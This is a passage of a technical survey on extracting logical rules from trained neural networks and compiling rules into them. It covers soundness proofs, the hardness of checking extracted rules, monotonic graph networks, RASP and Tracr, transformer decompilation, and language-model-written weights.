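The big difference was on XOR, where C5.0 did little better than guessing. C5.0 chooses one feature at a time, and neither of the two relevant numbers is useful without the other. The network's hidden units had already combined them, which gave ECLAIRE and NEUROLOGIC a better starting point. Access to hidden units can therefore help a method find a rule that a greedy search misses. But C5.0 failed because its search is greedy, not because it uses only the network's outputs. The exhaustive method of Lehmann and colleagues also uses only those outputs, and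 it has perfect fidelity whenever it can finish.

### Rules that explain and rules that replace

In 2004, Zhi-Hua Zhou distinguished two purposes of rule extraction that researchers had tended to mix. They may extract rules to understand a particular network, which calls for fidelity (agreement with the network's outputs), or to replace it with a readable classifier, which calls for accuracy. Rules cannot maximize both, since no network is perfect and rules that match it exactly would repeat its errors.

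KBANN's M-of-N rules for promoters therefore suit the second purpose better than the first. TREPAN's heart disease trees suit both, because they shared 91% of the network's errors and were nearly as accurate as the network. C4.5Rule-PANE, which Zhou developed with Yuan Jiang, serves the second purpose. It trains an ensemble of networks, uses the ensemble's answers as training labels, and learns rules from those.

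NEUROLOGIC's sixth-layer rules for DistilBERT cannot replace the model, because checking their conditions requires running it. The rules can only serve as an explanation, and for that purpose their fidelity to the model, which is not reported, matters more than whether they match its accuracy.

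## What it takes to prove that extracted rules are faithful

The fidelity figures for KBANN's M-of-N rules and for rules from deep networks all come from samples of inputs. They show how often the rules match the network on those inputs, but not whether they match it on other inputs or in which direction the rules go wrong.

Suppose the first road network classifies 1,000 nights, of which 100 are wet and freezing. The crew salts the road on ten of those 100, so the network predicts ice on the other 90. Rain falls on 60 of the 90, and snowmelt alone wets the road on the remaining 30.

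| Rule | Matches the network on | Predicts ice when the network does not | Misses ice that the network predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| icy ← wet, freezing | 990 nights (99%) | 10 nights | never |
| icy ← rain, freezing, not salted | 970 nights (97%) | never | 30 nights |

The rule about rain is sound because, on every input, the network derives every conclusion that the rule derives. The rule "icy ← wet, freezing" is unsound despite its 99% fidelity, but it is complete because it derives every conclusion that the network derives. More formally, T_N(I) and T_P(I) are the sets of conclusions that a network N and a program P derive from input I. P is sound if T_P(I) ⊆ T_N(I) for every I, and complete if T_N(I) ⊆ T_P(I) for every I. A program that is both sound and complete is equivalent to the network.

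Researchers do not always use "soundness" and "fidelity" in the same way. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, for example, has a section on "soundness" that measures fidelity, as the expected difference between the rules' predictions and the network's.

Sampling cannot prove soundness. If a rule agrees with the network on 300 random nights, one can be 95% confident only that they disagree on fewer than 1% of such nights. Trying every input, as Lehmann and colleagues do, can prove soundness but takes about a million queries for 20 true-or-false statements. If the program needs no negation and no rule has more than three conditions, 1,351 queries are enough, but someone has to know the limit on conditions in advance.

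A proof about the extraction method can replace some of these queries. *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) proves that its ordered search is sound and complete for regular networks, in which each input pushes the output in only one direction. For other networks, it proves only that the search is sound.

### Why extracting and checking rules is hard

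The standard hard problem in this area is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the formula's length, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for satisfiability.

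*On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) showed that extracting rules from trained networks is NP-hard in many cases. Learning the rules directly from data is also NP-hard in many cases, so leaving out the network does not avoid the difficulty.

Finding the smallest rule set is hard because a program that always found it could also decide satisfiability. A formula compiles into a network with an OR unit for each clause and an AND unit for the output. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the output never turns on and the smallest rule set is empty. Otherwise, the set contains at least one rule.

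Checking a rule that somebody has already extracted might seem easier, but Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that it is hard too. The proofs cover two kinds of network. In ReLU networks, a unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Boolean networks have threshold units, true-or-false inputs, and weights and biases of −1, 0 or 1. The rules come in four types:

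- propositional rules, which combine ranges for single values, such as "x₁ is between 2 and 5"
- oblique rules, which can also compare weighted sums, such as "x₁ + 2x₂ is at most 3"
- M-of-N rules, which count how many conditions hold
- monotonicity rules, which state that raising certain inputs can never undo an answer

| Question | Rule types | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule hold for this network? | all four | co-NP-complete |
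| Can any network obey all these rules at once? | propositional, oblique, M-of-N | co-NP-hard |
| Do the rules determine the output for every input? | propositional, oblique, M-of-N | co-NP-hard |

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. Here the proof is a counterexample, an input on which the rule fails. Co-NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in co-NP, as hard as showing that a formula is unsatisfiable. The last two questions are trivial for monotonicity rules. Every constant function satisfies all such rules, so the rules never conflict and never determine the output.

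For ReLU networks, Wurm starts from a formula whose clauses each join three literals (variables or their negations) with "or", and builds a network from it:

1. Each variable gets an input x between 0 and 1 and two units. One computes max(0, 2x − 1) and stands for "true", and the other computes max(0, 1 − 2x) and stands for "false". At most one of them is above 0.
2. Each clause gets a unit that adds its three literals and limits the result to 1.
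3. The output unit adds the q clause units, subtracts q − 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. It reaches 1 only if every clause unit is at 1.

The rule to check is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". If some assignment satisfies the formula, entering it as zeros and ones gives an output of 1, so the rule fails. Conversely, if any input gives an output of 1, every clause has a literal above 0, and rounding the inputs produces a satisfying assignment. The rule therefore holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

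The rule in this proof is very simple, so the difficulty comes entirely from the network. Wurm's proof for propositional rules on Boolean networks puts the difficulty in the rule instead, using the formula as its condition and adding an impossible conclusion. The rule then holds only if its condition can never be true. This proof is less relevant to extraction in practice, where conditions are usually short.

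These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may still be easy to check, as the road network was. Once one knows which ReLU units are active, every remaining constraint is linear and a standard program can solve the system quickly, but k units have up to 2ᵏ patterns of activity. Thrun's validity intervals were an earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, although Wurm knew of none.

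Wurm also proves that no finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules can completely determine a ReLU network's numerical output unless that output is constant. Where the output slopes, one can always shift it slightly within a small region without breaking a rule. This limit does not apply when a cut-off turns the number into a yes or no, because the regions where the output is yes have flat sides that finitely many oblique rules can describe.

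Even a single answer can be hard to explain. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) considers explanations that give the smallest set of active features enough to keep a classifier's answer at "yes". For example, a classifier might answer yes if a given formula holds or if all features are on, including one that the formula doesn't mention. If all features start on, some can be turned off without changing the answer only if the formula is satisfiable. Deciding satisfiability is NP-hard, so finding such explanations is also NP-hard for several kinds of classifier, including Boolean multilayer networks.

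### Graph networks and Datalog

One way around these results is to restrict the network so that its worst case is obvious. Recent work does this for graph neural networks, which researchers often use to predict missing facts in knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts such as kitchen(room2) and adjoins(room5, room2).

A graph network gives each object a list of numbers and updates it in layers. In each layer, an object's new numbers depend on its old numbers and on the sum, maximum or average of the numbers of the objects linked to it. Each type of link has its own weights, and because these are the same for every object, the network can correspond to rules with variables.

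The rules in question belong to Datalog, a language of first-order rules without function symbols. In its basic form it has no negation, and every variable in a rule's conclusion must also appear in its conditions. The rule for pantries is a Datalog rule:

- pantry(X) ← adjoins(X, Y), kitchen(Y), adjoins(X, Z), dining_room(Z)

The even/odd program is not Datalog, because it builds new numbers with a successor function and uses "not".

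A one-layer graph network can compute the pantry rule. For each room, it takes the maximum of "kitchen" over all adjoining rooms, adds the maximum of "dining room", and predicts a pantry if the total is at least 2. The same two weights work for any number of rooms, without any grounding. If the network used sums instead of maximums, a room between two kitchens would also score 2, so the pantry rule would still be sound but no longer complete, because it would not derive that prediction.

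### Checking a rule by running the network on its conditions

Suppose a network has no negative weights, its activation functions never decrease as their input increases, and it combines neighbors' values by sum or maximum. Adding a fact to the graph then cannot lower any value in the first layer, so it cannot lower any value in later layers either. This makes the network monotonic, meaning new facts can add predictions but never remove any. Datalog without negation has the same property.

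This makes soundness easy to check. To test the pantry rule, we run the network on a graph that contains only the rule's conditions. If the network doesn't predict a pantry, this graph is a counterexample. If it does, the rule is sound, because any graph in which the rule applies contains a copy of these facts, and additional facts cannot undo the prediction.

Two variables may stand for the same object, such as a room that is both kitchen and dining room, so the check has to cover every way of merging variables. The pantry rule has three variables, which give five cases, counting the one where none are merged. Five small runs therefore prove a statement about infinitely many graphs. Wurm's reduction cannot be built in such a network, because the output of the unit for "false" has to fall as its input rises.

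The guarantee can fail if the network has a negative weight. Suppose the network scores a room by adding 1 for an adjoining kitchen, adding 1 for an adjoining dining room, and subtracting 0.1 for each adjoining garage, and predicts a pantry if the score is at least 1.5. A room next to a kitchen, a dining room and six garages scores only 1.4, so the pantry rule is unsound. No other Datalog rule for "pantry" can be sound either, because enough adjoining garages would bring any room's score below 1.5.

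### Accurate networks without a single sound rule

In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) tested whether R-GCN, a popular kind of graph network, has this problem. They noted that two earlier systems, Neural-LP and DRUM, produced rules that could both derive facts the model did not predict and miss facts it did predict.

They took two existing knowledge graphs, one of English words and one of general facts, and added the consequences of known rules. Under some of these rules, one relation implies another or a relation holds in both directions. On the six datasets made with such rules, R-GCN was 92.2% to 99.7% accurate, but every output had a weakness like the one with the garages, so no Datalog rule was sound for any of these networks.

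The result is striking because the rules were so simple, and it shows that high accuracy does not imply sound rules. But the counterexamples may need far more links than any real object has. On ordinary data, a network with no sound rules might still follow the inserted rules almost perfectly, and the proof does not show how often they would fail there.

The researchers then set every negative weight to zero after each training step, which they call clamping. Accuracy rose on five of the six datasets and fell by 0.12 points on the other. Between 98% and 100% of the inserted rules were sound on the word data, and between 52% and 91% were sound on the general facts.

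Clamping hurt performance when some of the inserted rules contained negation, such as "T(X, Y) ← R(X, Y), not S(Y, Z)", because a monotonic network cannot learn such an exception. Morris and colleagues also tried a milder method, which sets the weights smallest in magnitude to zero until more than a chosen share of the outputs behave monotonically. The table shows results for two mixed datasets. "Sound" is the share of negation-free inserted rules that were sound for the network.

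| Outputs made monotonic | Accuracy, first dataset | Sound | Accuracy, second dataset | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 89.0% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| More than 0% | 79.5% | 0% | 77.2% | 0% |
| More than 25% | 71.1% | 8% | 71.2% | 10% |
| More than 50% | 69.6% | 30% | 66.8% | 34% |
| All (negative weights clamped) | 66.9% | 52% | 62.7% | 50% |

Recovering half the rules meant losing more than 20 percentage points of accuracy, on a task where guessing would score about 50%. On the second dataset, the fully clamped network found 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of its predictions were correct. The researchers concluded that it had learned the rules with negation but left out the exceptions.

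### Monotonic networks with scoring functions

The method in that study could predict a link only between two objects that already appeared together in some fact. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) removed this limit by using a scoring function, which takes the final lists of numbers for any two objects and calculates how likely a given relation is to hold between them. RESCAL, one such function, multiplies the two lists by a matrix for the relation, and is monotonic if the matrix has no negative entries. Functions based on the distance between the two lists cannot be monotonic, because raising a number in one list can move it further from the other.

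The same kind of check then works for rules about pairs of objects. The table gives results for RESCAL with maximums. The first three datasets contain inserted rules, and the others are standard benchmarks.

| Dataset | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, monotonic | Sound rules with one condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, one relation implies another | 92.7% | 88.6% | 104 of 605 |
| Words, symmetric relations | 96.1% | 94.3% | 42 of 605 |
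| Words, some rules with negation | 78.0% | 73.2% | 31 of 605 |
| fb237v1 | 58.8% | 91.0% | 4,797 of 162,000 |
| WN18RRv1 | 91.5% | 95.8% | 52 of 405 |
| nellv1 | 58.9% | 70.6% | 144 of 980 |

The restriction lowered accuracy by two to five points on the first three datasets, where 60%, 92% and 40% of the inserted monotonic rules were sound. It raised accuracy on the benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to less overfitting. The cut-off may also matter. On fb237v1, the unrestricted network found 96.5% of the true links, but only 55% of its predictions were right, which suggests that a cut-off chosen on the validation data was too low for the test data.

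A rule can be sound, meaning that it matches the network's predictions, without being true. With another scoring function, NAM, 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules on nellv1 were sound because the network predicted nearly everything. Only 52% of its predictions were correct.

A network's design can also force it to follow certain rules. The scoring function DistMult always gives a pair the same score in both orders, so if a network that uses it predicts that Anna is Ben's mother, it also predicts that Ben is Anna's mother.

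A more general limit, which also affected SHRUTI in the pantry example, is that the network's numbers don't always show whether two conditions involve the same thing. In the rule "grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)", Z must be the same person in both conditions, but the network calculates X's numbers and Y's numbers separately. Suppose X is the grandparent of somebody else and Y is the grandchild of somebody else. If nothing else distinguishes the families, X and Y have the same numbers as a real grandparent and grandchild. If the rule is sound for the network, the network predicts the real pair, so it also wrongly predicts that X is Y's grandparent.

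Morris and colleagues prove that each monotonic network that uses maximums is equivalent to a finite Datalog program. In principle, one can find this program by listing all rules of a certain tree-like form and keeping the sound ones. But with nine relations, two layers and 50 numbers per object, the theorem allows rules with more than 400,000 variables on each side. The experiments considered only rules with at most two conditions.

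### Absurd rules in networks that average

Averages cause a different problem, because a new neighbor can lower an average even when no weight is negative. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) shows that this severely restricts which rules can be sound.

Suppose the rule "smells_of_food(X) ← adjoins(X, Y), kitchen(Y)" is sound for such a network. It must then hold for a room that adjoins one kitchen and 999 other rooms, where the average for "kitchen" is 0.001. Since the number of other rooms has no limit, the network must make the same prediction for any room that adjoins anything, so the condition "kitchen(Y)" can be dropped. Morris and Horrocks prove that every sound rule in a broad class of monotonic rules reduces in this way to simpler rules that mention only X's own properties and whether X has certain kinds of link.

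Some of these networks have no equivalent program even in full first-order logic. For example, a network can predict a property for an object when at least half its neighbors have it, and first-order logic cannot express "at least half".

With negative weights clamped, the networks were 100% accurate on the data with symmetric relations, but had an average of only 0.4 sound monotonic rules. On WN18RRv1, they were 95.5% accurate and had no sound monotonic rules. In the 2024 study, all the inserted rules were sound for clamped networks that used sums on the same symmetric data.

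Some of the sound rules they did find were absurd. On LUBM, a dataset about universities, the networks had an average of two sound rules with no conditions, and on fb237v1, 29. Under one LUBM rule, everything is a publication. Publications in this dataset have no incoming links, so the network had little to recognize them by and learned to apply the label to every object. Another network applied the label "assistant professor" to anyone who advises somebody. The LUBM networks were still 91.5% accurate on the test set, so their accuracy gave little sign of such rules.

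### What a partial guarantee is worth

These absurd rules are informative because they are sound. If an ordinary extraction method produced a rule saying that everything is a publication, the extraction might be at fault. Soundness excludes that possibility, so whoever trained the network knows that the network itself needs fixing.

If each step of a derivation uses a sound rule without negation, the network reaches the same conclusion when it runs repeatedly on its own output. Rules with 99% fidelity don't guarantee this, because one wrong step can lead to others.

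An empty rule set is also sound, so soundness means little without a measure of coverage. The share of the network's predictions that the rules derive is a better measure than the number of sound rules, since a thousand rules may all apply to the same few objects. Morris and Horrocks report something close to this on LUBM, where simple sound rules accounted for all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions. They also prove that every prediction has a sound rule that explains it by describing the object's surroundings and limiting how many neighbors it may have. These rules averaged 25 conditions each, and a rule that specific may apply to hardly any other objects.

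Partial coverage matters most to someone who wants to know what a network will never do. If a rule for pantries is sound, the network predicts a pantry whenever the rule's conditions hold, but only a complete set of rules can guarantee that it never predicts one in other cases. The pantry rule is sound for the network that adds up a room's neighbors, yet that network also labels a room between two dining rooms a pantry, even when the house has no kitchen.

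## Compiling automata and programs into sequence networks and recovering them

A rule about text or DNA has to work on sequences of any length, so a network that follows it must carry information from one position to another. Recurrent networks do this by reading one symbol at a time and feeding their activations back in, while transformers combine information from many positions at once. Researchers have compiled finite automata into recurrent networks and short programs into transformers, and have extracted both again.

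### Automata in recurrent networks

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads symbols. An automaton needs only two states, "even" and "odd", to check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, a task called parity. It starts in "even", stays in its current state when it reads 0, and switches when it reads 1.

In 1996, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles showed how to write any such automaton into the weights of a recurrent network. Each state has its own unit, and the current symbol determines which links are in use. In a simplified version for parity, a 0 makes each unit copy its own last activation, and a 1 makes each unit copy the other's. With a weight of H and a bias of H/2, copying an activation a gives

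a′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−H(a − ½)))

Each copy is imperfect, and a long string needs many of them. The table shows the activation of the unit that should be on. This activation starts at exactly 1.

| H | After 1 symbol | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If H is 4 or less, the activation drifts toward ½ and the state is lost. KBANN's usual weight is therefore barely too small. Above 4, one unit settles near 1 and the other near 0, so errors don't build up as the string gets longer. Larger automata need larger weights, because every unit that should be off still sends a small signal. Omlin and Giles proved that with large enough weights, the network accepts exactly the same strings as the automaton.

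A trained recurrent network has continuous activations rather than labeled states. One way to extract an automaton is to run the network on many strings and cluster the activations. Each cluster becomes a state, and the observed moves between clusters become the transitions. The result depends on the clustering, since clusters that are too large merge states that should be separate.

In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav instead queried the network, adapting an algorithm by Dana Angluin. Two strings must lead to different states if some continuation makes the network accept one and reject the other. For parity, no continuation separates "1" from "10", so they share a state. The algorithm builds an automaton from such tests and compares it with a coarse division of the network's activations. If the two disagree about a string, running the network on it shows whether the automaton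 is wrong or the division is too coarse. Even if they agree, the automaton may be wrong, because both could miss the same distinction.

### RASP, a language for transformers

A transformer keeps a vector for each position in a text. In an attention layer, each position scores the positions it can draw information from, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted average of that information to its own vector. A layer may have several attention heads, each with its own way of scoring. Feed-forward layers then process each position's vector separately.

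Automata are a natural model of recurrent networks, but transformers had no such counterpart until Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, proposed the programming language RASP. It has three main operations:

- *Select* compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as having the same token (the word or symbol at a position).
- *Aggregate* averages a value over the positions selected.
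- *Elementwise* operations calculate something at each position separately, such as whether its token is an x.

A select and an aggregate together correspond to an attention head, and elementwise operations correspond to feed-forward layers. A program therefore indicates how many layers and heads are enough for a task.

Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the sizes indicated by RASP programs to reverse, count and sort symbols and to check brackets. Most were at least 99.5% accurate. Removing one layer lowered accuracy on reversing from 99.9% to 23.1%, but on sorting only from 99.8% to 99.0%. The smaller sorting network seemed to have used a different method. Because only a limited set of symbols could occur, it could count each one and work out the sorted order from the counts. A RASP program shows that a transformer can perform a task, but a trained transformer may do it differently.

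### Tracing a compiled program

RASP's own compiler outlined the architecture but did not produce the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that does, in six steps:

1. It turns the program into a graph of operations.
2. It works out which values each operation could produce.
3. It translates each operation into an attention or feed-forward block.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each comes after those it depends on.
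5. It reserves separate dimensions of the vectors for each variable.
6. It writes the weight matrices.

One of their programs calculates what share of the tokens so far are x. On the string "xacx", it produces these values:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this token an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of x so far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The compiled transformer uses 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input, including the token and its position, and the other two hold the two variables in the table. The first attention layer and the last feed-forward layer do nothing. The first feed-forward layer fills in the first row of the table. In the second attention layer, each position gives equal weight to itself and every earlier position, so the third position calculates (1 + 0 + 0)/3.

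### Superposition

Compiled weights are easy to read because each variable has its own dimensions. Training doesn't encourage this separation, and a trained network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

Suppose three features share two units, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing the negative values with 0 recovers the correct feature values. The features interfere when several are active at once, much like overlapping role vectors in a tensor product, so superposition works best for features that rarely occur together. The first unit cannot be interpreted on its own, because a value of −0.5 could mean the second feature or the third. Extraction methods that write a rule for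 each unit therefore have no meaningful units to start from.

Lindner and colleagues deliberately produced superposition by training a projection that compressed their compiled models into fewer dimensions. The program that counts x's needed only six numbers per position instead of 14. With eight numbers, the projection mostly kept separate dimensions for the important variables, dropped the irrelevant letters and let the codes for positions overlap.

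A sorting program compressed through limited training remained almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's. The compressed version seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each possible position.

### Decompiling trained transformers

A network's answers alone cannot show which program it runs. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates, but a method that only queries the resulting transformers could not tell the programs apart.

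Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, therefore start from the weights of ordinary trained transformers. Their pipeline has four main stages:

1. Translate the network into a dialect of RASP. Each path that information can take through the layers becomes a variable, which describes tokens or positions where possible. This avoids having to interpret the network's own dimensions. The translation is exact only if a fixed scaling can replace layer normalization, an operation that rescales each vector according to how spread out its values are.
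2. Prune the program by removing parts that hardly affect the output.
3. Replace the feed-forward operations with known functions where possible, such as "keep only the largest entry".
4. Replace the remaining matrices with standard conditions such as "same token" or "previous position", or make them sparse and round their entries to whole numbers.

Decompilation counts as successful if, on at least 90% of test inputs, the program gives the same answer as the network at every scored position. This criterion measures fidelity but does not prove soundness.

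Huang and colleagues trained a separate model for each task on inputs of up to 50 tokens, then tested whether it still worked on inputs of up to 150. The models had one, two or four layers with up to four heads each, and represented each position with up to 256 numbers.

One recovered program copies a list in which no token repeats. First, every position stores the token before it. The program then finds the position whose stored token matches the current one, and writes the token there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the program has just written 23, it finds the position of the 6, which stores 23, and writes 6. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models.

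Another program checks brackets nested at most four deep. Attention computes averages, so it gives the program the shares of tokens that are opening and closing brackets, but not their counts. A special marker appears once, at the start, so its share is that of a single token. The program allows another opening bracket as long as the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share.

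Pruning could greatly shorten programs. A four-layer model that finds the most frequent symbol produced a program of 16,201,616 lines, which pruning cut to three. A one-layer model for the same task produced a 56-line program, which pruning cut to an equivalent three-line program.

### The link with length generalization

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) explains that transformers can easily represent the functions defined by short RASP programs, and therefore conjectures that transformers trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. If they generalize because they have learned such a program, decompilation should work on the models that generalize and fail on the others.

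| Tasks | Models generalized to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. On parity, the best model was 93.9% accurate on inputs of up to 50 tokens but 63.2% on those of 101 to 150, although a two-state automaton solves the task at any length.

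The link between generalizing and being decompilable is strong but not exact. Huang and colleagues also trained ten models from different random starting points on each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 models, 56 generalized and 56 could be decompiled, but not always the same ones. On one copying task, all ten generalized but only seven could be decompiled. On another task, two could be decompiled although none generalized.

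Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on models that don't generalize to the models themselves, which may rely on tangled shortcuts. This calls for some caution, because the method also failed on five formal languages where models did generalize. Those models needed their original layer normalization, so they may use an algorithm that this pipeline cannot express. Unpredictable behavior on long inputs only partly explains the other failures. Of six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones, three still could not be decompiled when the program only had to match them on short inputs.

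### Rules for attention features in GPT-2

A language model learns many tasks at once, so researchers have tried to describe parts of one instead of the whole. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, worked on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads. To deal with superposition, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each vector from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then looked for rules that predict when a feature in a head's output is active, and described three kinds:

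- Skip-gram rules turn a feature on when one token follows another at any distance, such as "then" after "If".
- Absence rules turn it off. One feature is active at the end of web addresses but is suppressed if "twitter" appears earlier.
- Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. Another feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

Most features could be described well with about 100 skip-gram rules each, many more than the nine that described the whole promoter network. The fit was worse in later layers. The test compared each feature's 100 strongest activations with 100 cases where it was off, so it did not measure how well the rules predict weak activations.

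Absence rules are easy to miss when people interpret a feature by looking at examples that activate it. Friedman and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how many features involve them, from over a quarter to a majority. But they confirmed the suppression directly in the first layer, where adding more copies of the suppressing token lowered the feature's activation further.

### Weights written by language models

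In 2026, researchers began using weight-space programming, in which a language model writes the weights of other networks from a task description, without training them. In KBANN and Tracr, a person or a compiler does the translation into weights, but in weight-space programming the language model does it and also has to work out the solution.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) tested this on 20 unpublished puzzle games. Nine language models received each game's source code but not the test levels. They wrote weights for a fixed network with 57,289 parameters, designed their own networks, or wrote ordinary Python programs. The table gives results for the four strongest models with feedback and for trained networks.

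| Player | Test levels solved |
|---|---|
| Python programs | 97–100% |
| Networks that the models designed and wrote | 68–90% |
| Fixed network, written weights | 33–56% |
| Fixed network, trained on the other levels | at most 11% |
| Fixed network, trained on all levels, including the test levels | 90% |
| The best model's own designs, trained from scratch | 1% |

Weights written by the language models generalized much better than trained ones, but the comparison is uneven because the models were given the rules, while training used only examples. The 90% result shows that the fixed network can represent good solutions. The networks the models designed were essentially programs, with 93% of their parameters exactly zero and most of the rest small whole numbers or powers of two.

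Lehmann also tried to improve the written weights with reinforcement learning that rewarded the network for completing a level. On six of the games, standard training reduced success from 50% to 1%. Adding random noise a ten-millionth of the weights' typical size lowered success from 51% to 31%, mostly by changing weights that had been exactly zero. KBANN's compiled networks, by contrast, withstand small random changes to their weights and improve with training. Two of three language models produced weights that could withstand noise when asked, but training still ruined the networks because its first update became 10 to 100 times larger.

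In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) chose tasks with exact answers and proved that 12 of the 15 written networks are exact on every input in a stated range. One of the 12 needed a correction to a single constant. The proofs also cover rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

One of these networks checks the last digit of 16-digit card numbers. Each digit adds between 0 and 9 to a total, so only 145 totals are possible. Checking them all took a tenth of a second, whereas trying all 10¹⁶ numbers would be impractical. The proofs can also predict where a network fails. The shortest-path network is exact for distances up to 4,096 and, as predicted, gave its first wrong answer at 4,097.

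A language model then wrote networks for 30 new specifications, each in a single attempt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that 25 of the networks were exact. The other five, which calculate taxes, were within 11 cents of the correct amount for every whole-dollar income up to $2 million. The specifications came from only four families of task, and the prompt included a hint about a useful construction, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of rules.

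They also trained the same architectures on examples. The written networks are exact on all the tasks in this table.

| Task | Accuracy after training | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Card-number check | 49–51% | 50% |
| Day of the week, in centuries not seen in training | 7–15% | 14% |
| Roman numerals from 1,000, trained on smaller ones | 0% | – |
| Network routing | 98.2–98.5% | – |
| Checking completed Sudoku grids | 100% | 50% |

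The card check is hard to learn because, for any 15 of the 16 digits, exactly one value of the remaining digit makes the number valid. Knowing only 15 digits therefore doesn't help predict validity, and training has no useful partial pattern to start from. Writing the weights from the specification avoids this problem because the rule is already known.

### Beyond small models

The networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved exact are not transformers. Huang and colleagues recovered complete programs only from transformers with at most four layers, each trained on a single task. Their initial translation grows exponentially with depth. By their formula, it would take about 6 × 10³² lines for GPT-2 small, although their method prunes in stages and never writes it out in full. They doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, but a model may contain short programs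 for particular tasks, as its induction heads suggest. They have not yet tested this.

Sun and Toneva suggest interpreting a small model and then checking whether a larger one works the same way. Their measure compares the models' internal representations, and a score near 1 means the measure does not distinguish the two mechanisms. They tested it on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In two families of language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies that examined the models' mechanisms had found the same division. The measure does not produce rules, so someone still has to interpret the smaller model.

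## Why the approach was not scaled up

The language models in wide use today do not start from an expert's rules. KBANN and CILP use a rule set to choose a network's initial weights, which d'Avila Garcez and Odense write was long the most common way to combine logic with neural networks. CILP++ still worked this way in 2013. More recent systems tend to apply the rules during training instead.

Publication counts cannot date this change precisely, partly because researchers keep renaming the idea. In *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025) reviewed networks whose connections follow biological knowledge. These networks are called "visible", "knowledge-primed" or "biologically informed", among other names, and the review's main database search would have missed one of the founding papers. Selby and colleagues still found 86 papers and strong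 growth since 2020. Ciatto and colleagues counted 117 methods for putting symbolic knowledge into trained models, besides the 132 for extraction. Researchers are therefore still interested in both operations, but compiling rules directly into weights has become less common.

### Few tasks had both rules and examples

Towell and Shavlik chose the two DNA problems because they belonged to "a small collection of real-world problems" with both a roughly correct domain theory and classified examples. Later work suggests that the collection stayed small, since EITHER, Rapture, NEITHER and CILP were all applied to the promoter problem.

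Biologists have since built large public databases of pathways, which are groups of genes and molecules that work together in a cell. These databases weaken the explanation but do not remove it, because they record which genes belong together, whereas the promoter rules gave the conditions for answering "yes". Biologists still lack a complete theory of, say, which tumors will spread.

### More data and inputs without names

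KBANN's lead over an ordinary network shrank as the training sets grew, and on splice junctions it disappeared. In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (2021), Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues found a similar pattern with P-NET, a network whose connections follow biological pathways. They compared it with a fully connected network that had the same number of parameters, training both on between 100 and 811 tumors. P-NET had the higher average score at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only up to 500 tumors. Each comparison used just five divisions of the data, so the test could have missed a small advantage at larger sizes.

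d'Avila Garcez and Odense accept part of this explanation. Citing a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, they write that results improved when networks were freer to learn without expert guidance.

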